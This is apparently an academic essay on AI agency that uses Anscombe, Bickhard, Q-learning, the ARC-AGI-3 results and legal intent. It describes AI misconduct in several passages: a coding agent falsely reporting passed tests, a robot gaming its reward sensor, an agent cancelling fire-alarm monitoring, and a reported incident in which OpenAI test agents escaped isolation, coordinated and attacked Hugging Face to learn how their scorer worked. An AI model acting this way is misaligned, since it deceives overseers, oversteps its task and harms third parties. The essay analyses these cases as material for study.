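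Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no such experiment could settle whether a model's reports are real commitments. Drawing on Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, he holds that making a commitment means having a place in a social practice where others can challenge what you say and hold you to it. He thinks behaviour alone cannot show that a system has such a place. If he is right, a chatbot that accurately describes its own states is still not answerable for its descriptions. But Anscombe's distinction between the two lists depends on what someone should correct when words and deeds disagree, rather than on having a place in such a practice. Researchers can look for that distinction in a computer's behaviour.

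### When the statement and the log disagree

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix an error in how a program handles dates, and to check its work however it thinks best. The agent changes the code, writes "I am running the full test suite" and sends a command. The log shows that the command ran in the wrong folder and found no tests. There are several things the agent might do next:

- It reports that all the tests passed. Its statement was merely fluent.
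- It reports that it ran no tests, and stops. It has corrected its record, as the detective should.
- It finds the right folder and runs the tests. It has corrected what it did, as the shopper should.

Like Campbell's coffee drinker, a good agent would correct both, because it can't change the fact that its first command found nothing. The agent would show practical knowledge by keeping its stated aim and changing the command.

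This test isn't enough by itself, because an agent might have learned in training to retry any command that finds nothing, whatever it had said it was doing. The experimenter should also interrupt the agent before it sends the command and change its statement to "I am running only the date tests", leaving everything else the same. If the agent then runs the date tests, and looks for them when the command fails, the statement is guiding what it does. If it still runs the full suite, the original statement only described what it was going to do anyway. As a check, the experimenter should reword the original statement without changing its meaning and confirm that the command stays the same.

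An agent can also follow a statement too easily, as happened in the maze experiment with reasoning borrowed from another decision. If a programmer checking a repair found "I am deleting the tests" in her notes, she would wonder who had written it. The experimenter should therefore try a statement that makes no sense given the task, which an agent that understood what it was doing would reject.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to words that are not their own. They found questions on which a model had a consistent preference, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text in the model's name that favoured the other option. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual choice and whether, when asked, it identified the text as not its own. They did not measure how often agents'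 statements disagree with their logs.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never identified its own text as inserted. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it returned to its usual choice in 48.6 per cent of trials. In 25 per cent of trials, it did so without identifying the text as foreign. When the researchers instead wrote the beginning of its answer, it identified the insertion but still followed it in 28 per cent of trials.

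When the model goes back to its usual choice, it looks like it is correcting a mistake in performance. A functionalist can say that a preference that survives interference and keeps guiding the answer plays much of the role of an intention. But recovering from interference doesn't require an intention, since a cork pushed under water also comes back up. Wang and colleagues accept that their experiments can't easily distinguish awareness of an insertion from a strong tendency to give the same answer. A follower of Anscombe would want the model to go back because it recognises that the text is not what it meant.

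Wang and colleagues also gave models logs of work on real software problems and asked the models whether they had written the logs. GPT-5.2 was more likely to say it had written a log if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of them, including most of the logs of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on these logs but was close to chance on ordinary conversations, and in some cases it cited hidden formatting tags as a clue. These answers are at best predictions based on cues in the log. They suggest that asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for checking whether its statements guide its commands while it works.

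The coding agent's purpose also matters. Suppose it finds the right folder and all the tests pass, but none of them involves a date. If it was running the tests to check its repair, it should now write one that involves a date. If it reports success instead, it has completed a step without understanding what the step was for, and so fails Schwenkler's requirement that an agent connect what it is doing with its purpose in doing it.

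If an agent passed every version of this test, a functionalist would have good reason to say that it knew what it was doing. A follower of Anscombe could no longer object that its statements were only records of its behaviour. She could still ask whether checking the repair was the agent's own aim, or whether the agent was making its commands meet a standard that mattered only to the user.

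## Can a machine fail by its own standard and learn from it?

When a coding agent's first command finds no tests and it then looks for the right folder, it seems to have learned from a mistake. Sceptics who press the objection from error say that this is a mistake only for the people who wanted the tests run. One way to assess this claim is to work through a simple learning method by hand.

### A robot at a door

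Suppose a robot is standing at a closed door that it can open only by pulling. It can push or pull, and nothing in its program says which will work. The program uses Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, and corrects the estimate after each attempt by this rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

- s is the state the robot is in, here standing at the closed door, and a is the action it takes.
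- Q(s,a) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever it estimates to be best. The arrow means that the program replaces this estimate with the value on the right.
- r is the reward it receives straight after the action.
- s′ is the state it is in next, a′ stands for any action it could take there, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest of its estimates for those actions.
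- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.
- α (alpha), the learning rate, is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how far one result moves the estimate.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It is the reward the robot has just received, plus its new estimate of future reward, minus its estimate before it acted.

Let both estimates start at 0.5 and let α be 0.5. The designers set the reward at 1 if the robot gets through the door and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each attempt ends the trial, so there is no later reward and the term with γ is zero. The robot pushes and the door stays shut. Its estimate for pushing becomes 0.5 + 0.5(0 − 0.5) = 0.25. Pulling now has the higher estimate, but Q-learning programs usually make some choices at random so that they don't settle on one action too early, and this robot happens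 to push again. The estimate for pushing falls to 0.25 + 0.5(0 − 0.25) = 0.125. Then the robot pulls and gets through, which raises its estimate for pulling to 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

The robot tried pushing twice and pulling once, at least in the sense that its program chose each movement from two alternatives and used the result. Both pushes failed because pushing never opens this door. The correct estimates were 0 for pushing and 1 for pulling, so every attempt revealed an error in the program's estimates, even the successful pull.

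The robot detected that each result differed from its estimate, but it did not detect why the door had stayed shut. Bickhard says that an interaction presupposes things about the environment without explicitly representing them, and that when the interaction fails, at least one of these presuppositions must be false. Pushing presupposes that the door opens away from the robot, is unlocked, and has nothing heavy behind it. The robot's estimate falls to 0.125 whichever of these is false.

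Psychologists used error-driven learning rules to explain how animals learn. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, trace these rules to conditioning experiments, which showed that learning depends on how well one thing predicts another, not just on how often the two occur together. An early version, the "delta rule", adjusts the connections between inputs and outputs to reduce the prediction error. Adding layers to such networks led to backpropagation, the method used to train modern neural networks, and extending the predictions over time led to reinforcement learning.

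A model of learning doesn't necessarily learn, just as a model of a storm isn't wet. But the robot is more than a model of something else, because it is now more likely to get through the door.

### Prediction errors and failures

The prediction error is distinct from the robot's failure, since either can occur without the other. After ten more failed pushes, the estimate for pushing would be about 0.0001, so the next failed push would produce almost no prediction error, even though the door would still be shut.

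A failure can produce no prediction error. Suppose the robot stays at the door after a failed push and can try again, and that γ is 1, so a later reward counts as much as an immediate one. At the start, its highest estimate for its next action is still 0.5 after a failed push, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the robot learns nothing from the failure. If γ were 0.9, the error would be −0.05, a small penalty for the delay.

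A prediction error can also occur when nobody has made a mistake. If a program estimated Albert Pujols's chance of a hit at 0.359, his batting average in 2003, its estimate would be right. If it counted a hit as 1 and an out as 0, it would still register an error of 0.641 after every hit and −0.359 after every out.

The rule does not distinguish a false expectation from a mistake in performance either. Suppose the program selects "push", but the gripper catches on the handle and pulls the door open as the robot rolls back. The rule will credit pushing with the success. A person whose sleeve caught on the handle would not conclude that pushing works, because she would realise that she had pulled. To do the same, the robot would have to compare the movement it made with the one it had selected. Sensors in its joints could make this possible, but engineers would have to add the comparison to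 the learning rule.

### Whose standard the reward is

The program changes an estimate when a result doesn't match it, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list to match the basket. When the door stays shut, the program changes what the robot is likely to do next and leaves the reward alone, as the shopper swaps the margarine for butter. So the reward, not the estimate, sets a standard for the robot's behaviour. Nobody chose the values 0.125 and 0.75, and Räz would say that the robot owns them because it learned them, but the designers chose the reward.

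The reward can still differ from the designers' standard. Suppose they want the robot to get through the door, but the program rewards it whenever a sensor on the frame reads "open". The robot might learn to shake the frame until the sensor misfires. It would then meet the program's standard but fail the designers', and it would correct itself only by the program's. Something similar can happen with real systems. Chai and Railton describe a release of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change intended to make its answers more agreeable had made them sycophantic and less useful.

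The sceptic is therefore wrong to say that a machine's errors can only be errors by its makers' standards. She can still say that the standard in the program is not the robot's own, because the robot cannot question it. Chai and Railton point out that animals and people revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans, and that fixed responses take less thought but make an agent less able to adapt. They do not think agency requires goals set from outside. Designers could give the robot a second program that changed its reward, but they would then have to decide what that program should aim at. People may be in a similar position, since they must already have some standards in order to choose others.

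### Labels, self-play and second attempts

Supervised training corrects a network against labels. The network's outputs don't affect the input it receives next, so it cannot learn by observing the effects of its outputs. The same is true when a language model learns to predict text, where the next word is the label. After training, a network usually has no labels to compare its outputs with, which is why Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya could say that a network fooled by painted wrinkles had made no mistake from its own perspective.

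AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It used the results to improve its evaluation of positions, and each improvement gave it a stronger opponent. According to Chai and Railton, its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input.

The rules of chess determined what counted as winning for AlphaZero, but human players don't choose those rules either. But a person can set the standard aside, for instance by deliberately losing to her young daughter. AlphaZero had no other aim that could compete with winning.

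A language agent can learn from a mistake during a task without any change to the model's weights. For example, if an error message shows that a program needs a password, the agent can supply it in the next command. But a fresh copy of the agent may make the same mistake on the same task.

Bickhard and Campbell hold that learning requires a change in the system. If the system is only the model, nothing has been learned, but the agent also includes the record of its work, which has changed. Similarly, a woman with severe amnesia might correct a mistake during a conversation and repeat it the next day, but she did notice it the first time. The distinction between learning in training and learning within a task is also becoming less sharp. Chai and Railton mention recent "test-time training" methods, which let agents adapt during a task.

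### Acting as a kind of experiment

Chai and Railton argue that every action is also a form of experiment. An agent acts expecting a certain result, and if the result is different, this counts against the agent's model of the world. They conclude that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry."

The argument also requires that the agent find out what happened. If I post a letter and never hear whether it arrived, I have acted on an expectation without testing it. With that condition added, the argument seems right and helps in assessing each step of Bickhard's case against encodings.

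His first premise is that a system must detect its own errors to learn from them. The robot at the door detects its own errors. Its prediction error is a value in its own program, and that value affects the robot's next choice without anyone having to look at it.

An experiment can test whether an encoding is wrong, although he also says that the only way to find out is to compare the encoding with what it represents. Suppose the robot's camera classifies the door as one that opens with a push. The robot can't compare this classification with the door itself, but it can push the door. If the door stays shut, that is evidence against the classification, though not proof, because it may be locked.

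The arm gives the robot a source of information besides the camera, as the bumper did for the robot that hit a glass door. This counts against the premise that a system has only the encoding to go on. The reward sensor could also mislead the robot. If it always signaled success, the robot would learn that pushing works. But Bickhard requires only that errors be detectable in principle, not that the system detect every one.

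Bickhard next argues that a system that represents things only by encoding them cannot detect its errors. This may be true, but it doesn't apply to the robot, because its estimate of 0.125 indicates what pushing is likely to bring about. That is close to Bickhard's own account of representation, although one number for future reward gives much less information than an indication of a particular outcome.

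He could reply that the robot has only malfunctioned, without representing anything falsely. His example is a poison molecule that docks on a cell in place of the normal chemical signal and sets off activity inside it. Something has gone wrong, but the cell has not represented anything. The robot differs because it had an estimate that turned out to be wrong, and it revised that estimate.

The designers chose the rule that lowers an estimate after a disappointing result, but they did not decide that pulling would end up with the higher estimate. The same program would have learned to push if the door had opened that way. This counts against the argument's conclusion that the machine's apparent learning was designed in.

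### Games without instructions

The robot has only two actions and is programmed to detect when it has succeeded. A harder test would put a system in an unfamiliar environment where it had to work out for itself what its actions do and what counts as success. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in machine reasoning, built a set of games for this purpose and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

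Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what it has to do to win.

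The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, though this does not mean that everyone can solve every game. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two people completed on first sight. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

For each level a system completes, the foundation calculates a score by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person takes by the number the system took, then squaring the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. This scoring rule penalises systems that succeed only by trying everything.

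When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, at 0.50 per cent after rescoring. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, a figure quoted by Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three scores come from games that the foundation does not publish.

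Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with a different harness, the program around the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

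OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. These results support counting the record of a task as part of the system that learns, because the harness let the model use more of what it had already worked out without changing its weights.

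A harness can also contain knowledge that its builders gained from the games. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University built, but in another game it scored zero with or without the harness. So the 99.95 per cent that Strands Agents claims for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness may partly reflect what people had learned from the games. This worry applies less to the Provider Adapter, which uses general features for managing memory.

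Training may also have prepared a model for the games. The foundation believes this happened with earlier versions of its benchmark. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have less to learn from a new one.

Still, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed just by trying everything. But as ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

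### Recovering from mistakes and repeating them

A good score doesn't show how a system dealt with its mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined this in 160 replays by two models that scored below 0.5%. The models sometimes abandoned a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. They could also be right about an action's immediate effect but wrong about how the game worked. A player can infer from a failure that something is wrong but not what, so it may learn the wrong lesson.

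*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares mistakes by people and language models on the 25 public games. It uses 144 successful runs from 64 people, who were asked to think aloud while playing, and 119 successful runs by language models with specially built harnesses. It distinguishes wrong beliefs about a game's rules, attempts that missed their goal, and slips in which the player's input was not what they intended.

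| Kind of mistake | Corrected by people | Corrected by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a rule | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Attempt that missed its goal | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |
| Slip in carrying out a move | 134 of 136 | 6 of 7 |

One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then corrected that belief after discovering that clicking on its white end was enough. Another clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing had happened, and moved the pointer, correcting only his action. A computer can correct both its beliefs and its actions.

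Liu and colleagues' study is good evidence that language models can correct mistakes of these kinds, but the similar rates of recovery are weak evidence that they do so as reliably as people. The researchers included only successful runs, which left out players and models that never recovered well enough to finish. They recorded only 15 wrong beliefs in people, perhaps because people don't say everything they think, whereas the models wrote their conclusions down. They also used a language model to label much of the data, though they checked samples by hand.

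The study is also relevant to the idea that acting is a kind of experiment. People pursued a goal and gathered information at the same time in 28.4 per cent of their actions, and the models did so in 30.5 per cent. When looking for information, people explored something unfamiliar without a definite hypothesis in 40.6 per cent of their actions. The models did so in 10.7 per cent, though another 35.5 per cent of their information-seeking actions combined several purposes. Bickhard and Campbell think learning must begin with blind trials, and people seem to use something like them more than the models do.

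Some systems deliberately look for their own errors. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that chooses actions that could show its model of a game is wrong. The paper reports a score of 78.40 per cent on the foundation's community leaderboard, where the foundation does not check results by default.

Astra went further when researchers let it write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting, and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize reports that it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed. So designers do not have to write every test a system uses to detect its errors.

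### What would have to be at stake

This evidence shows that computation can model learning guided by error, but it does not answer the objection that nothing is at stake for the machine. The foundation paid its human players five dollars for each game they solved. If Astra fails, somebody has paid for the run, but the next run can start with the same model, unchanged by the failure.

A failure can be the player's own even when there is no prize. Someone who plays just to pass the time still fails if she gets stuck. The sceptic will say that she at least cares a little about winning. If caring requires feeling, the objection is about consciousness rather than whether a machine can detect errors and learn from them. The sceptic would also have to show that an agent must be conscious to act intentionally.

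Bickhard's work suggests a better reply, because his account of what matters to a system does not mention feeling. What matters depends only on whether a process helps keep the system in existence, not on the system's history. He says that if a lion suddenly popped into existence, its heart would still serve a function. By the same reasoning, the fact that engineers built a machine does not in itself prevent it from having something at stake.

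Bickhard contrasts a flame, which helps to maintain itself, with a chemical bath that lasts only as long as something outside supplies the chemicals. A language model is more like the bath, because it runs only as long as a company supplies the power, and solving a game does nothing directly to keep the power on. But suppose the robot at the door had to get through the doorway to reach its charger, and also had to find replacements for its worn parts. If it kept pushing, it would eventually stop working for good. On his account, the robot's estimate for pushing would then matter to the robot itself, regardless of who wrote the program.

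This reply supports part of the sceptic's case. The same learning program could run in that robot and in a simulation. If only the robot has anything at stake, the program alone does not give it that stake. The sceptic can therefore say that computation is not enough to give a system a stake, but not that a computational system could never have one.

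## What the answer changes when people call artificial systems agents

Suppose a company that rents out flats asks a language agent to cut the running costs of one of its buildings. The agent cancels the contract with the firm that monitors the fire alarms, and for a month nobody would have called the fire brigade if the alarms had gone off. When the residents find out, one of them says the agent did it on purpose. She might mean any of four things.

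When someone says that a company's software agent cancelled a contract to save money, she might mean only that it is useful to treat the agent as wanting lower costs and believing that cancelling contracts will lower them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. If she is right, the company can expect the agent to cancel the lift maintenance contract next, and should step in before it does. Her claim implies nothing about blame or about what anyone owes the agent.

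She might mean that the agent had only derived agency. She should then ask what its makers and users wanted, and what they ought to have foreseen. The company wanted to cut costs but may never have wanted to leave the alarms unmonitored. In that case the agent had derived agency in cutting costs but not in leaving the residents unprotected.

A stronger claim is that the agent had a goal of its own in a minimal sense. On this view, it cancelled the contract because it represented cancelling as a way to save money, and it would have kept the contract if it had learned that the cancellation fee was larger than the saving. If so, the cancellation wasn't a glitch, and engineers can change what the agent does by changing its goals or its information. But a rat that presses a lever for food may have this much agency, and we don't blame rats for what they do.

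The strongest claim is that the agent acted intentionally in the full sense, with practical knowledge. This would mean that it had a reason for cancelling the contract, knew what it was doing under some description, and would have corrected the mistake if it had cancelled the wrong one. If the claim is true, we could ask the agent why it acted and give its answer some of the authority we give a person's. Blame would still require more. A four-year-old who hides her father's keys does so intentionally, but she may not understand why it matters if he is late for work.

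### Turning legal intent into conditions on a program

In criminal law, the same harm can be a more or less serious offence depending on what the person intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, tries to define intent in the legal sense for programs. Programs can't commit crimes, because they are not legal persons, but a court might still want to know a program's intent as evidence about its owner. Someone who uses a program as a tool for a crime is guilty of that crime. It is harder to say who is guilty if the program learned the harmful behaviour without anyone asking for it.

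Ashton bases his definitions mainly on English and American law, so that a programmer's test for intent has some chance of matching a court's. On his main definition, an agent directly intends a result of its action if:

1. It could have done something else.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
4. Either it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

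An agent can directly intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. An agent that directly intends a result also directly intends any means necessary to achieve it.

The law can also treat some side effects as intended, under what lawyers call oblique intent. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Ashton's definition covers side effects that the agent thinks are almost certain to follow from its action. It also covers those the agent thinks are almost certain if it achieves its aim, so the man can't excuse himself by saying the bomb was unreliable.

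Suppose the letting company's agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the monitoring firm will accept an early cancellation. The agent directly intends to lower the costs because it could have left the contract alone, it can read the accounts, it estimates that cancelling could lower the costs, and lowering them is its aim. It also directly intends to end the contract, because it can't make this saving otherwise. Leaving the building unmonitored is a side effect, since the saving doesn't depend on it. This side effect is only 60 per cent likely when the agent sends the request, but it is almost certain if the saving comes about, so the agent obliquely intends it as well. Ashton judges intent at the time of the action, so these conclusions would hold even if the firm refused the request.

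The verdict does depend on what the agent itself predicted. If it never registered what the contract was for, it did not intend to leave the building unmonitored, even if that result would have been obvious to a person. A court could instead ask whether the agent was negligent, but would have to decide whether to compare it with a reasonable person or a reasonable program. Ashton sees one advantage in judging programs, since investigators can look inside them. This may not always help because, as he notes, some programs trained by reinforcement learning do not explicitly predict the results of their actions. The robot at the door, for instance, stored only how much reward to expect from pushing.

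The second half of Ashton's fourth condition makes direct intent too easy to establish. A landlord who sends a roofer up to mend a leak knows that the roofer could fall, and would be less likely to if he stayed at home. By this definition, the landlord directly intends the fall. Ashton defends the condition on the grounds that courts infer people's aims from their actions. That is a reasonable rule of evidence, since a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head can hardly deny that he meant any harm. But as a definition, it removes the distinction between aiming at a harm and risking it. The verdict on the letting company's agent doesn't depend on this half of the condition, because the agent does aim to lower the costs.

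Legal intent also covers more than Anscombe's notion of intentional action. In her view, the man at the pump who is only doing his job does not intentionally poison anyone. Under Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends to poison the people in the house, because he knows that filling their supply will almost certainly poison them. Ashton's ten requirements for a system to be capable of intent include a causal model of the world, plans and preferences, but not consciousness or practical knowledge. A court that adopted his definitions could therefore find that a program intended a result while philosophers still disagreed about whether it had done anything intentionally.

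In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case Ashton discusses, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind instead. After a software failure at a cryptocurrency exchange, programs traded at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so it asked what the programmer had known and intended when he set the price nine months earlier. It rejected the exchange's argument. This approach treats the program as having only derived agency, which makes sense when a person has settled in advance what it will do.

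Lawyers may need another approach for programs that learn. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* cites recent legal work suggesting that existing rules on vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, can apply to AI agents. The letting company might then have to compensate the residents even if nobody could show that it had intended or foreseen the cancellation.

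### Acting through a machine

The manager who gave the agent its instructions may also be unable to explain the cancellation. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply Anscombe's question "Why?" to people in her position. In their example, a man drawing a robot uses an AI tool to draw its arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he may have to say that this is just how the AI did it. A painter can't fully predict how watercolour will spread either, but he can explain the effect by his technique. Zhang and Varshney conclude that the tool has reduced the man's practical knowledge, and with it his agency.

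They do not think making the tool more transparent would be enough, because a complete technical account of the shading might contain nothing the man could recognise as a reason for it.

People often rely on others who know more, and this doesn't seem to make them any less agents. Zhang and Varshney explain this with an account of shared action by the philosopher Ben Laurence. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know why that rope matters, but he can refer the question to the captain. He still acts intentionally as one of the crew, because someone in the crew knows what they are all doing. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI tool in this way, because it isn't conscious and so can't share a purpose with anyone.

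They assert without argument that AI tools aren't conscious, and consciousness may not make the difference. Suppose the manager uses a spreadsheet to work out a tax bill, and someone asks why she paid £412. The spreadsheet isn't conscious, but she can refer the question to the accountant who wrote the formula. Referring the question to someone is harder with a trained network, because perhaps nobody chose to shade the arm that way or to cancel that particular contract, and then there may be no reason unless the system had one of its own.

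The loss of agency is also limited. The man is intentionally drawing a robot, even if he doesn't intentionally shade its arm in that way. If he looks at the arm and decides to keep it, he can say why. Similarly, the manager intentionally cut the building's costs but did not intentionally leave the alarms unmonitored. This clears her of meaning to endanger the residents, but not of carelessness, because she could have checked what the agent was about to cancel.

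### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to ask how much agency a system has. In their view, agency is a status that people give one another when they interact, not a property of an individual. That status can vary with the observer and the setting.

Timaite and Castelle draw on work by Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who distinguish two sides of agency, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame an agent for what it does, and that the agent can have a right or a duty to do it and to give reasons for it. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included some kind of flexibility, but only one included any kind of accountability.

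Timaite and Castelle also worry about who benefits from calling a system an agent. If a letting company says that its AI agent decided to cancel a contract, it can sound as though the company had no part in the decision. They call trying to avoid liability this way "agency washing". They think talk of AI agency will make sense only when people or the law consistently hold such systems accountable. They give the example of self-driving cars, which California has both allowed to operate and stopped from operating.

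They are right that examining the agent's network alone can't show who should compensate the residents. People have to decide that through laws and contracts. But it doesn't follow that agency is only a status. If a woman's neighbours hold her accountable for a fire she didn't start, they are mistaken about what she did, even if everyone agrees with them. An infant can reach for a toy before anyone expects him to answer for it. It seems better to say that people grant accountability, and that when they do, they should consider, among other things, whether and how someone acted.

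Agency washing would be a bad excuse even if the agent had acted intentionally. Employees act intentionally, and their employers are still responsible for much of what they do.

### Whether agency is enough for moral status

If a system can act, people might also owe something to it. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally for their own sake by about 2035. One reason is that such systems might be conscious. Another is that they might have what Long and colleagues call robust agency. This second argument has two premises, one about morality and one about computers:

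1. Robust agency is enough to make something matter morally for its own sake.
2. Some computational features, such as certain forms of planning or reasoning, are enough for robust agency and will exist in AI systems in the near future.

Long and colleagues claim only a non-negligible chance that both premises are true. They think this is enough to oblige AI companies to start assessing their systems. They also warn that people could mistakenly harm systems that matter morally, or waste effort caring for systems that don't.

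Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue more fully that agency is connected with welfare. On one leading theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If this is right, anything that has desires can be better or worse off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents already have desires. Their main example is a character in Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each run on a language model with a stored memory. The character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, the character wanted a party, and if the desire theory of welfare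 is right, getting one made it better off.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is an open question whether language agents are conscious, but they deny that something must be conscious to have welfare. Many people will object that nothing can be good or bad for something that feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a person's life can improve during a dreamless sleep if something she wanted happens in the meantime. A defender of the consciousness requirement could answer that the sleeper is still capable of being conscious. But then something that had this capacity and never used it could have welfare, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes the requirement much less appealing.

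They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then imagine giving it one unchanging experience, of a plain white field. If its achievements and satisfied desires did not benefit it before, they would hardly start benefiting it now.

The example of the white field shows that not just any experience is enough, but a defender can say that the right kind is still necessary. Perhaps getting what they want is good for someone only if they can be pleased or disappointed about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of desire don't mention feelings. This is true, but those theories mainly explain how desires lead to action, and a state could lead to action without its satisfaction being good for anyone.

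Suppose the Smallville researchers had edited the file of the character who planned the party overnight, replacing "party" with "poetry reading" and changing its memories to match. The next day, the character would have invited everyone to a poetry reading just as busily. It is hard to believe that the edit would have harmed it, whereas a similar change to a person's brain would be a serious wrong. Someone who thinks agency is enough for moral status has to explain the difference. They might require goals that the agent has reflected on and made its own, but then minimal agency would not be enough.

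### A motive ascribed to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test, rather than by stealing the answers.

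The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says they used this written reasoning to identify why the agents joined. The main motive seemed to be to understand the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' work for about 30 per cent. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable.

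If ascribing a motive is just a useful way to predict behaviour, METR's statement is true as long as it helps us predict what the agents would do. It should lead us to expect most of them to go for information about the scorer even when the answers were just as easy to get. That would be useful to anyone designing the next test. But the motive has to help us predict more than a simpler description would, such as that the agents are persistent. OpenAI's report, which Reece (2026) quotes, says that they rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible. Persistence may explain why they kept going, but it doesn't explain why so many were interested in the scorer.

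METR's statement fits badly with the idea that the agents had only derived agency. The agents' work on the test may have served OpenAI's purposes, but attacking another company did not, and it was not part of the task OpenAI had set. Someone who thinks all of an AI system's purposes come from people would have to treat the statement as shorthand. It might mean, for example, that people had trained and tested the agents in ways that made them pursue high marks. That person would then ask what OpenAI knew and should have foreseen, which METR did not set out to investigate.

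As a claim about minimal agency, the statement means that the agents represented learning about the scorer as a way to pass, and that this led them to join the attack. The written reasoning is some evidence for this, since the maze experiment showed that such reasoning can affect what a model does. However, METR found that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something interesting. Some were willing to ruin their own chances of passing to get information for the others, so it is unclear how far their goals had the coherence Shea requires. A better test would be to tell some agents, in a sealed simulation, exactly how the scorer worked. The claim would be supported if they then lost interest in the attack, as some rats stop pressing the lever once they are full.

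If the agents had full intentional agency, they attacked in order to understand the scorer, and they knew what they were doing. The transcripts seem to support this, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, so its judgement may have guided its behaviour. Most of the agents that expressed doubts carried on anyway, but this doesn't show that they acted unintentionally, since people often do things they think they shouldn't.

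The transcripts only record what the agents wrote and did, not whether different stated reasons would have led them to act differently. A student who breaks into an office to find out how her exam will be marked knows that she is breaking in, and why, without reading her own notes. We can therefore accept METR's statement as a prediction, and perhaps as a claim about minimal agency, without accepting that the agents were like her.
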